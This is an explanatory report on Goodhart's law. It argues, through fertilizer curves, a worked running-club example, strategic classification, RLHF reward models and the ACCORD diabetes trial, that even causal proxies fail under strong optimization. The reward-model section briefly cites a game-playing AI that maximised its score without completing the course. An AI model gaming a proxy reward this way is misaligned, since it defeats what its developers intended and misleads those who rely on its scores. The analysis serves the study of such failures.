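# Why proxies that cause the goal can still fail under strong optimization

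## Proxies, causes and optimization

Water makes a houseplant grow, but only within a range, and more than the plant can use kills it. The surplus fills the air spaces in the soil, and the roots die because oxygen reaches them too slowly. *Opportunities for Improving Waterlogging Tolerance in Cereal Crops* reports that gas diffuses about 10,000 times more slowly in water than in air. Dying roots take up less water, so the plant wilts, and inexperienced owners often respond by watering it again. The University of Connecticut's *Houseplant Watering Recommendations* ranks improper watering as the leading cause of houseplant deaths.

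Agronomists have measured the same kind of curve for fertilizer. For *Reduced irrigation decreases the optimal nitrogen threshold of greenhouse tomatoes*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grew tomatoes for two years at four rates of nitrogen. Compared with no nitrogen, 150 kilograms per hectare raised the yield by about 34%, 300 kilograms by about 53%, and 450 kilograms by about 34%. A straight line fitted to the results for the first three rates would have predicted a gain of roughly 80% at 450 kilograms. The best rate was 344 kilograms under full irrigation and 280 when the plants got less water.

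The shape of that curve matters wherever people measure one quantity and adjust it to raise another. A common rule is that adjusting something that causes the goal is genuine improvement, while adjusting something merely correlated with the goal is gaming. Nitrogen does cause tomatoes to grow, so under a literal reading of the rule, every extra kilogram counts as genuine improvement, including those past 344.

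### Goals, proxies and error

The *goal*, V, is the quantity one wants to increase. The *proxy*, U, is the quantity one measures and optimizes in its place. For example, a school wants its pupils to read well, but it measures their test scores. The *error* is the proxy minus the goal, e = U − V, with both on the same scale. If a pupil's reading deserves a 70 and the pupil scores 74, the error is 4. People use a proxy because they usually can't observe V or e directly.

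People learn to trust a proxy from cases that arose before anyone optimized for it. The range those cases cover is the proxy's *ordinary range*. For the grower who had never gone above 300 kilograms, the ordinary range ended at 300.

*Optimization pressure* is how far a process moves outcomes towards high proxy values. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models its simplest form as a threshold, where the process keeps only cases with a proxy value of at least c, and raising c increases the pressure. A college applies little pressure if it admits the top half of its applicants by test score, and a great deal if it admits only the top one in ten thousand. The *turning point*, if there is one, is the amount of optimization beyond which more of it lowers the goal.

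Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This popular version comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who presented a version of it at a conference on monetary economics in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his conference paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart's own wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, was narrower. He wrote that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The name now covers at least four different mechanisms, according to Manheim and Garrabrant.

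### What it means for a proxy to cause the goal

Many scientists and statisticians take the claim that one variable causes another to be about what would happen if someone changed the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, so anyone who observes a low reading should expect a storm. But moving the needle by hand brings no storm, because the reading and the storm share a cause and neither affects the other.

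Moving a barometer's needle by hand is an *intervention*, which is a change to one variable that can affect other variables only through that variable. In Judea Pearl's notation, which most of the field uses, do(X = x) means setting X to the value x. A storm is likely given a low reading, but do(reading = low) leaves the probability of a storm unchanged. Clean interventions are harder to arrange than the notation suggests. For example, if a doctor gives patients a drug that has no effect and they recover because of the placebo effect, giving them the drug helped, but not through the drug's own action, so their recovery is no evidence that the drug works.

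On this account, an effect is the difference in outcome between two settings of the cause in given circumstances. The effect on a goal V of moving a proxy U from u to u′ is the expected value of V under do(U = u′) minus its expected value under do(U = u). The tomato trial was a set of interventions, since the experimenters chose the nitrogen rates, and the effect depends on which two rates are compared. Going from 0 to 300 kilograms raised the yield by about half, and going from 300 to 450 lowered it by about 12%. Both are causal effects of nitrogen on the same variety of tomato in the same greenhouse.

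A proxy is *causally valid* if intervening to raise it within its ordinary range also raises the goal. Nitrogen qualifies, at least for a grower who has never used more than 300 kilograms. The barometer reading does not qualify at any value.

### People who respond to a decision rule

Researchers have used the contrast between causes and correlates mostly in *strategic classification*, the study of how people or systems change themselves in response to a rule that makes decisions about them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with success at school. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the school counts them can buy many that nobody reads.

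Hardt and colleagues turned the story into a game with two moves. One player, Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and may alter the features it uses, but each change subtracts from Contestant's payoff. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by getting in and will make any change that subtracts less than 2. Jury tries to classify people correctly by their original features. Scoring Jury this way rests on the pessimistic assumption that no change can alter what a person deserves.

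The assumption that raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged is fair for unread books. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that it fails for a student who studies harder to clear an admission threshold. That student has become a better candidate, and a school would want to encourage this. Switching to a weaker school can raise a student's class rank without making them a better candidate.

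Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally defined the difference between improvement and gaming in causal terms. Informally, *improvement* is a response to the rule that raises the goal, and *gaming* is a response that raises the score without raising the goal. Their running example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If skilled engineers simply tend to contribute more, an applicant who contributes to impress the company does not become a better engineer. If contributing teaches people to program, the company's rule makes its applicants better. Data on contributions and skill can look the same in both cases. Plausibility is also a poor guide. Miller and colleagues mention employers who reward punctuality in the hope of higher productivity, which sounds sensible, but the evidence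 does not support it.

Podimata, like others in strategic classification, divides features into causal ones and "proxy" ones, so a proxy by definition does not affect the goal. This report uses the word more broadly, for anything that stands in for the goal, including one of the goal's causes.

Work on improvement also usually assumes that the outcome is monotone in the features that affect it, which means that more of such a feature never makes the outcome worse. This assumption fails for the tomatoes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) adopts monotonicity and describes it as standard. The assumption is probably harmless for modest changes by applicants to a college or a bank, since studying more, for example, rarely leaves someone knowing less.

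### Reward models and training

Applicants run out of money and time, which keeps most of them near the ordinary range. An AI system in training has no such natural limit. The training procedure scores many outputs, shifts the system towards whatever scored well, and repeats this for as long as the developer pays for the computing. The system does not need to intend anything for this to happen. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, and that AI therefore makes them especially pressing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an early case in which a system trained on a badly chosen reward for a racing video game reached a high score without completing the course.

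For language models, the score often comes from a second model, called a *reward model*. There is no formula for whether an answer is helpful, so developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to give scores that account for those choices. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% for an answer that leads by one point. The reward model will score any text, including text unlike anything people compared. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this signal "at best a proxy objective", and Kwa and colleagues trace its errors to too little data and human biases, among other things.

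*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them, and finally let the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A model's *policy* is the distribution of outputs it produces, and the *base policy* is that distribution before the proxy was optimized. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with training on example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

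Developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes the average score minus β times the distance between the new policy and the base policy. An applicant in strategic classification faces a problem of the same form, weighing the value of the decision against the cost of changing. Unlike the applicant, who can't set the price of books, the developer chooses β.

*Best-of-n* is a simpler way to optimize the same score, without any training. The system draws n outputs from the base policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 this is the base policy, and a larger n means more optimization pressure. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that best-of-n often gets more reward than reinforcement learning at the same distance from the base policy. The method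 is also convenient for experiments because n is a single whole number that is easy to increase.

### KL divergence

The distance in the RLHF penalty is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. For each output, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, and then averages these logarithms over the outputs of the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

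Beirami and colleagues work through a model with two possible outputs, one better and one worse, each with probability one half. Best-of-4 returns the worse output only if all four draws are bad, which happens 1 time in 16. The divergence is therefore (15/16) · ln(15/8) + (1/16) · ln(1/8), or about 0.46 nats. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the shortcut many papers use, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence, not the exact value the literature had taken it to be. The two columns on the right show how far apart the bound and the exact value can be in this example.

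| n | Chance of the worse output | Exact KL (nats) | Shortcut (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1/65,536 | 0.69 | 1.84 |

The exact figure can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because a policy that always gives the better output cannot be optimized further. Real language models have vastly more possible outputs, and the shortcut is close to correct for them as long as n is small enough that the same text is unlikely to be drawn twice.

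A small KL divergence means that the policy has changed little on average, but a rare output can still become much more likely. Suppose the base policy produces some bizarre text one time in a million and the new policy produces it one time in a hundred, with everything else in its old proportions. That text has become 10,000 times more likely, yet the divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than the divergence in the table for going from an even split to three to one. How much this can damage the goal depends on how extreme the errors on rare outputs get.

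### Heavy and light tails

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution, the bell curve, the chance of landing more than 10 standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 10²³. For 100 standard deviations it is about 1 in 10²¹⁷⁴, so small that nobody will ever see such a value. Extreme values are much more common under a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², with x measured in units of the smallest possible value. The chance of exceeding 10 units is 1 in 100, and the chance of exceeding 100 units is 1 in 10,000.

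A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Kwa and colleagues define X as heavy-tailed if eᵗˣ · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. For example, a power law is heavy-tailed and a normal distribution is light-tailed. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so their scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues still treat such scores as heavy-tailed if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range.

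If two independent draws from the power law add up to more than 100, a single huge value is almost certainly responsible, because at least one draw exceeds 100 in about 2 of every 10,000 pairs, while both exceed 50 in only about 1 of every 6 million. If two independent normal draws add up to more than 10 standard deviations, both are almost certainly large, because both exceed 5 in about 1 of every 10¹³ pairs, while at least one exceeds 10 in only about 1 of every 10²³. A proxy score is also a sum, of the goal and an error, so if only the error has a heavy tail, a very high score can come almost entirely from the error.

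## Why a proxy that causes the goal can still fail

Heavy-tailed errors can spoil a proxy whether or not it causes the goal. A simpler failure can occur without random error, when the proxy causes the goal and both are measured exactly, but the effect changes sign beyond the values anyone has tried. How much this damages the causal rule depends on the version of the rule. Miller and colleagues give the most careful version.

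### Improvement as a causal effect

In the model that Miller and colleagues use, a person has features x, such as a job applicant's open-source contributions, work history and coding scores. The person knows the decision rule f and can take an action a that changes the features to x + a, at a cost c(a; x). The model assumes that the person picks the action that maximizes

f(x + a) − c(a; x).

This action is the *best response* to the rule, and the formula for it doesn't include the goal. An applicant who can easily add contributions will add them whether or not they learn anything from making them.

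Finding out what the response does to the goal takes a causal model. For each person, one asks what V would have been if the features had been x + a, given that they were in fact x. Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule brings about as the average of this quantity over everyone, minus the average of V before anyone responded:

I(f) = E[V after the best response to f] − E[V].

Miller and colleagues classify the rule as encouraging improvement if I(f) is positive, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. In the hiring example, I(f) is positive if contributing to open-source projects teaches people to program, and zero if it doesn't.

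The company can't look up which of these is true, and the paper's main theorem shows that it can't avoid the question either. Suppose a procedure takes data and a cost function, returns a rule with I(f) above zero whenever such a rule exists, and otherwise reports failure. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who had this procedure could use it to find the direction of causation. When two variables are directly linked but nobody knows which causes the other, the user can declare the second to be the goal and choose a cost function that makes changes to the first free and all other changes too expensive for any reward to justify. If the first variable causes the second, some rule produces improvement, so the procedure returns one. If the second causes the first, changing the first can't affect the second, so the procedure reports failure. Each run determines the direction of one link, so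 a diagram with 30 links takes 30 runs.

Observation alone generally can't settle the direction of every causal link, so a designer who reliably produces improvement must have gained causal knowledge from somewhere, such as experiments. Miller and colleagues stress that someone who does no causal reasoning could still design good incentives, but is very unlikely to.

That is a strong case for thinking about causes, and later work has built on it. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that a suitable rule based on causal features makes no errors at any level of effort above some threshold, though they assume that the outcome score never falls as those features rise.

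Miller and colleagues need a much weaker assumption for their theorem. For every cause, some way of setting it must raise the effect on average. This holds for a broad class of models, though it can fail, for instance when the effect is the cause multiplied by a random number that averages zero. The assumption doesn't require that more of the cause is always better. The rule they construct in the proof rewards people for reaching one particular value of the feature, chosen because it does good, and not for going past it. The theorem guarantees nothing about a rule that rewards every additional unit.

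### A proxy with a peak

Suppose a running club wants fitter members and decides to pay them for training. Let u be a member's weekly hours of training, and let the goal be fitness, in points, with

V = u − u²/20.

The numbers are invented. Members have so far trained between 0 and 4 hours a week, which is the ordinary range. Within that range, every extra hour makes a member fitter, so hours of training are a causally valid proxy for fitness.

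Take a member who trains 2 hours a week, so that V is 1.8. The club pays one unit per hour, and adding a hours costs the member a²/(2k) in time and effort. The member's gain from adding a hours is

a − a²/(2k),

which is largest when a = k. The member therefore moves to 2 + k hours, and k measures the optimization pressure. A member with a lot of free time has a high k. If the club doubled its payment, members would add twice as many hours, just as if k had doubled.

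Putting 2 + k into the formula for V gives a change in fitness of 0.8k − k²/20. The last column of the table shows what a straight line fitted to the ordinary range would have predicted.

| k | Hours reached | V | Change in V | V predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | +1.4 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 5.0 | +3.2 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 18 | 1.8 | 0 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 22 | −2.2 | −4.0 | 17.7 |

The member's fitness peaks at k = 8. Between 8 and 16 the member is still fitter than at the start, so I(f) is positive, but a weaker incentive would have done more good. At 16 all the benefit is gone, and at 20 the member is much less fit than before the club paid anyone. The member's own surplus, payment minus cost, is k/2, so it keeps growing as k increases. If members care only about the payment, they have no reason to stop at 10 hours.

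I(f) is an average, so it can also be positive when some members lose fitness. Suppose members start evenly spread between 0 and 4 hours, and k is 14 for all of them. Fitness rises by 1.4 on average, so the rule counts as encouraging improvement. But a member who started at 0 gains 4.2, while one who started at 4 loses 1.4. Miller and colleagues also define improvement separately for people with the same features, and that definition would show the difference.

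The club would find little warning in its records. The best-fitting line over the ordinary range is about V = 0.8u + 0.13. Its error there never exceeds 0.14, and it accounts for 99.6% of the variation in fitness, but at 22 hours it is off by almost 20 points. A randomized trial that assigned members to between 0 and 4 hours of training wouldn't have helped, because it would have confirmed that training causes fitness and produced the same line.

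Noise makes the bend even harder to see. If each measurement of fitness had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, five members would usually be enough to show that training helps, but the club would need about 280, spread evenly over the range, for its estimate of the bend to typically be two standard errors from zero. Even then, the data would be compatible with a peak anywhere from about 6 hours up.

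The causal diagram stays the same as k goes from 2 to 20, with one arrow from training to fitness. No hidden factor drives both, and members report their hours truthfully. Someone who checked only whether the arrow exists would approve the payments at every value of k.

The formal definition handles this case correctly, since I(f) is −4.0 at k = 20 and should be negative. Only the word "gaming" fits poorly, because the person honestly trained for 22 hours and got hurt. The mistake is to infer that acting on a feature is improvement because the feature causes the goal. Miller and colleagues don't endorse that inference. They say that only changes to causal features can lead to improvement, which makes changing a causal feature necessary, whereas the inference treats it as sufficient.

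### Improvement through a feature that isn't a cause

Miller and colleagues give a counterexample to the opposite shortcut, the assumption that a rule based on a non-causal feature must encourage gaming. Let X be a cause of the goal V, which equals X plus random noise, and let Z be V plus more noise. For example, X could be practice, V skill at programming, and Z the quality of a portfolio. The employer looks only at the portfolio, which reflects skill but has no effect on it.

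Whether applicants improve now depends on the cost of changing practice and portfolio together. Changing them by a = (a₁, a₂) has cost ½aᵀCa, where C is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with determinant 1 that gives every nonzero change a positive cost. Its off-diagonal entry, C₁₂, is negative if increasing both together costs less than the sum of the costs of increasing each alone. The best response changes practice by −C₁₂ and the portfolio by C₁₁, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

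With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.75, for example, applicants practise more and their skill rises by 0.75. This might happen if practice makes it easier to produce good work for the portfolio. If C₁₂ is +0.75 instead, with the same causal diagram and the same employer's rule, time spent polishing the portfolio comes out of practice, and skill falls by 0.75.

So the causal diagram alone doesn't show whether a proxy will fail. A designer also needs to know how much effort and money each change takes, because that determines which changes people make to optimize the proxy. The designer then needs to know how those changes affect the goal.

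### What the word "cause" leaves open

On the interventionist account, training is still a cause of fitness at 22 hours, just as nitrogen was still affecting the tomatoes when it lowered their yield. The twenty-third hour changes V by −1.25, a bigger effect than the third hour's +0.75. Most scientific usage also leaves the direction of an effect open. For example, people say that temperature affects how fast bacteria grow without meaning that hotter is always faster.

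According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B, and they connected this with A raising the probability of B. If "cause" means that, it is close to true by definition that increasing a proxy that causes the goal will promote the goal. But then whether training causes fitness depends on which amounts of training are compared. Going from 2 hours to 10 would qualify, but going from 2 to 22 would not. A designer could no longer sort features into causal and non-causal ones once and rely on the list afterwards, which was the appeal of choosing proxies that cause the goal.

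Woodward (2000) calls a generalization *invariant* if it would still hold under a relevant class of changes, and invariance comes in degrees. The club's line holds to within 0.14 under changes that keep training between 0 and 4 hours. The vaguer claim that more training makes people fitter holds up to 10 hours. Both generalizations are causal, but a person could exceed the limits of either by increasing training enough.

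### When every part of the proxy does good

The running example has a peak in u itself, but a proxy can fail even if it uses only features that never do direct harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why, using a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better if the others stay the same. A robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

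Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The goal is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because these are easier to measure.

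Suppose the system starts with illustrative values of 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18, and that no attribute can go below zero. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. An optimizer that raises revenue and engagement together can pass through this point, but it continues until both are about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the goal also rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Every possible pair of proxy attributes eventually led to a loss.

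They also prove a general version of the last step. If the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimizer could still trade some of it for a higher score.

Each attribute in the proxy has a positive direct effect on the goal at every level, but raising it does harm by taking resources away from everything else. A designer could test each feature with the others held fixed, find that all of them help, and still see the goal fall. Similarly, the runners' twentieth hour of training might do no damage by itself but still ruin a member's fitness because it takes time away from sleep.

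Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also argue that under fairly general conditions the loss can be arbitrarily large. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in a philosophy journal, Neth accepts the model but objects to this claim. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the missing attributes can fall far enough, which may not be possible in reality. It also excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously fail for such goals too.

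Neth's example has two nonnegative features, happiness x and beauty y, with the goal x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone reduces beauty to zero and gives a total of about 4.25. That is about 1.75 less than the total in a world that started with x = y = 3, and about 0.25 more than in one that started with x = y = 2. Increasing happiness and beauty equally could have brought either world to a total of about 6.6.

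Neth proposes replacing the original condition with one about the present state of the world. Some feature missing from the proxy must currently be above its minimum, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the present. If so, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition seems to hold for many things people value, but each case needs its own argument. Neth acknowledges that the result concerns only the long run. It gives no estimate of how much optimization is too much. Neth also calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it near the starting point raises true utility, and notes that such a proxy may stop being valid as optimization continues.

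### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant first divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using basketball to illustrate all four. Manheim and Garrabrant later developed the post into their paper.

*Regressional Goodhart* happens because selecting for a high proxy also selects for error, so the goal falls short of what the proxy suggests. In Garrabrant's basketball example, height helps, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. *Causal Goodhart* happens when someone intervenes on a proxy that doesn't cause the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

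*Extremal Goodhart* happens when the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values of the proxy. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. *Adversarial Goodhart* happens when using a proxy gives other people a reason to exploit it for their own ends, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

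Height is a cause of basketball ability in both the regressional and extremal examples. Checking that a proxy causes the goal protects against causal Goodhart, and perhaps against some adversarial cases, but not against regressional or extremal Goodhart.

A later post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional type isn't really Goodhart's law. If seven-footers are still better on average than people of 6 feet 3 inches, then height is as good a measure at the top as it was before, and it was always imperfect. The objection has some force, but it doesn't apply to the extremal type, where the measure does get worse.

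Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. They call the first model insufficiency. The true relation is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that is accurate only where they looked. Their example is fitting a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms are small in the observed region. The running club did this when it fitted a straight line to a quadratic.

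In the second form, a change in regime, the relation itself is different past some point. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The club would face a change in regime if fitness were 0.8u up to 10 hours and then dropped by 10 points because members got injured.

The difference affects whether anyone can predict the failure. If the club had exact measurements and knew the curve was quadratic, it could work out the whole curve, including its peak, from three members within the ordinary range. But no amount of data from that range would reveal the injuries. The club would need observations from beyond 10 hours or some understanding of how bodies break down.

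### Selecting and intervening

Garrabrant distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other types by whether the failure disappears when one selects cases that already have a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce them. The barometer example is causal Goodhart by this test, since anyone who wants to see a storm can find one by picking days when the reading is low.

The result is different for the runners. If the club selected people who already train 22 hours a week, and the same formula applied to them, their fitness would be −2.2. Selecting these people works no better than making members train that much, so the failure isn't causal Goodhart. The test works only if both cases use the same value of the proxy. If the club could select only from its current members, it would never get past 4 hours, and selection would look safe because there was nobody extreme to choose.

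Selection alone can reach harmful extremes if there are enough candidates. Garrabrant describes a proxy and a goal that are positively correlated, but whose values can only form points inside a circle around the origin. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, more draws raise both values. But the point with the highest possible proxy value has a goal value of zero, and with enough draws the selected point will be close to it. The circle's boundary then determines the outcome, and the correlation no longer matters.

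Manheim and Garrabrant define regressional and extremal effects as ones that require selection pressure but involve no intervention by the *regulator*, their word for whoever uses the proxy. They put interventions under the causal type and note that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones. That seems to describe the runners, but the proxy doesn't cause the goal in any of the three causal cases they describe: intervening on a shared cause of proxy and goal, intervening on something between them, and setting the proxy directly while the goal stays as it was. A coach who ordered members to train for 22 hours would be intervening on a real cause and pushing it too far, which is a borderline case in their scheme.

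A club that pays its members, and leaves the hours to them, is easier to place. Manheim and Garrabrant have a category called the non-causal cobra effect, in which a regulator gives someone else an incentive to raise the metric and that person's efforts produce an extremal failure. (The name refers to a story about colonial India, in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them.)

Two later posts suggest how to classify the coach's failure. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) reserves the term causal Goodhart for actions that change the causal structure, such as removing birds that eat crops without realizing that they also eat pests. On that view, a mistake about a causal relationship can lead to regressional or extremal failures, but it isn't causal Goodhart. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz) sorts failures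 by whether people were wrong about which variables affect which, the function that connects them, or the distribution of the random parts. Causal Goodhart is a mistake about structure, and extremal Goodhart is a special case of a mistake about the function. The coach's failure is extremal because the coach knew the structure but had the wrong function.

The label matters in practice because Garrabrant recommends different remedies for the two types. For causal Goodhart, Garrabrant advises checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it. The coach could check this, correctly conclude that it does, and still injure the members. For extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant advises choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to a situation drastically different from those in which people learned to trust the proxy.

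### Whether this is only extrapolation

Garrabrant's main example of extremal Goodhart is sugar. Humans evolved to like sugar at a time when it was scarce and correlated with nutrition and survival. They then got very good at obtaining it, ate far too much, and became less healthy.

A reader commenting on the post objected that our ancestors' taste for sugar was accurate, since they would have benefited from more of it. The problem, in the reader's view, was that the preference had no upper limit, while the benefit of sugar eventually turned negative. The reader distinguished proxies that someone can hack from accurate proxies where people have misjudged the underlying reality, and considered extrapolating beyond one's data a different problem from Goodhart's law. A better example of Goodhart's law would be artificial sweeteners, which break the link between sweetness and calories even at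 ordinary levels of sweetness.

Garrabrant replied that the example was a good one because sugar had benefited our ancestors. Our taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce, so it was, in effect, fitted to a sample with little sugar in it. Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between past data and present conditions isn't always a case of Goodhart's law. But here the mismatch arose because people optimized for sugar and made it abundant, so the optimization itself caused the proxy to fail.

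The reader is right that the club's line is wrong at 22 hours, however someone reaches that number. A researcher who used the line to predict the fitness of professional triathletes would make the same mistake without optimizing anything, and the standard warning about extrapolation would cover both cases.

Still, Garrabrant's reply covers something that the standard warning doesn't. The researcher can solve the problem by collecting data on triathletes, but the club has no fixed population to study, because its own payments determine how much people train. If it raises the payments, members will change their training again, and last year's data may no longer cover anyone. Members also move towards whatever the rule pays most for. If the rule is based on the fitted line, it always pays more for more hours, and the line overestimates fitness by more and more as hours increase.

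The dispute is partly about what "Goodhart's law" means. Under the reader's narrower definition, the law would cover only broken links, such as the one between sweetness and calories, and checking for causation would be a good defence against much of it. But the runners would be just as badly hurt at 22 hours a week under either definition.

A defender of causal reasoning can answer that the designer should have asked a better causal question. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* makes this argument. According to its abstract, a correlation between a surrogate and its target does not show whether improving the surrogate will keep helping as optimization pressure increases. The talk proposes treating optimization as a feedback system, like a governor that adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimization stops being useful once further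 improvements in the surrogate no longer come with improvements in the target.

The club could do this by raising the payment in small steps and testing members' fitness after each step. It would see the gains shrink and could stop near 10 hours without knowing the formula. But someone would have to keep measuring fitness itself, which the club may have been counting hours to avoid.

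## Clinical trials of treatment targets pushed past the ordinary range

Doctors treat many chronic diseases by moving a measurement, such as blood sugar, towards a target value, because they expect this to help patients live longer with fewer complications. The measurement is the proxy and the patient's health is the goal. Medical researchers often test directly whether pushing the proxy further still helps. They randomly assign each patient to one of two targets, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance, and then count deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

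These trials usually report hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.22 for death means that patients given the more ambitious target died at a 22% higher rate than the others. The 95% confidence interval, given here in brackets, is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the trial hasn't clearly shown a difference.

### Blood glucose in type 2 diabetes

Glucose in the blood sticks to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, called *glycated haemoglobin* or HbA1c, reflects a person's average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. HbA1c is too high in people with type 2 diabetes, and doctors prescribe drugs to lower it.

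Lowering HbA1c from high values helps. The United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), which published its main results in 1998, compared strict and conventional treatment in newly diagnosed patients. Over ten years, median HbA1c was 7.0% with strict treatment and 7.9% with conventional. According to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, strict treatment reduced damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* reports that the strictly treated patients also had less disease of the large blood vessels in the years after the trial.

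Observational data suggested lowering HbA1c further. *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) cites studies in which each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with a 15–20% higher cardiovascular risk.

The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes trial (ACCORD) tested whether aiming for a normal HbA1c level would prevent heart attacks and strokes. In *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) describe 10,251 patients with an average age of 62 and a median HbA1c of 8.1%. All had cardiovascular disease or additional risk factors for it. The target was below 6.0% for the intensive group and 7.0 to 7.9% for the standard group. After a year, the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%.

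The main outcome (a nonfatal heart attack, nonfatal stroke or death from cardiovascular causes) occurred in 352 patients in the intensive group and 371 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04). But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). According to the US National Institutes of Health, its heart institute stopped the intensive treatment for safety reasons after an average of 3.5 years instead of the planned 5.6.

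Riddle and colleagues report that death rates in the two groups were the same for the first two years. In the third year the rate was twice as high in the intensive group, so a two-year trial would not have shown the harm.

The investigators then moved all participants to the standard target and continued to follow them. Over five years, the hazard ratio was 1.19 (1.03 to 1.38) for death and 0.82 (0.70 to 0.96) for nonfatal heart attacks. Someone who tracked only nonfatal heart attacks would have concluded that the lower target was working. HealthDay reports that, after a median of 8.8 years, the period of intensive treatment had a neutral effect on the main outcome.

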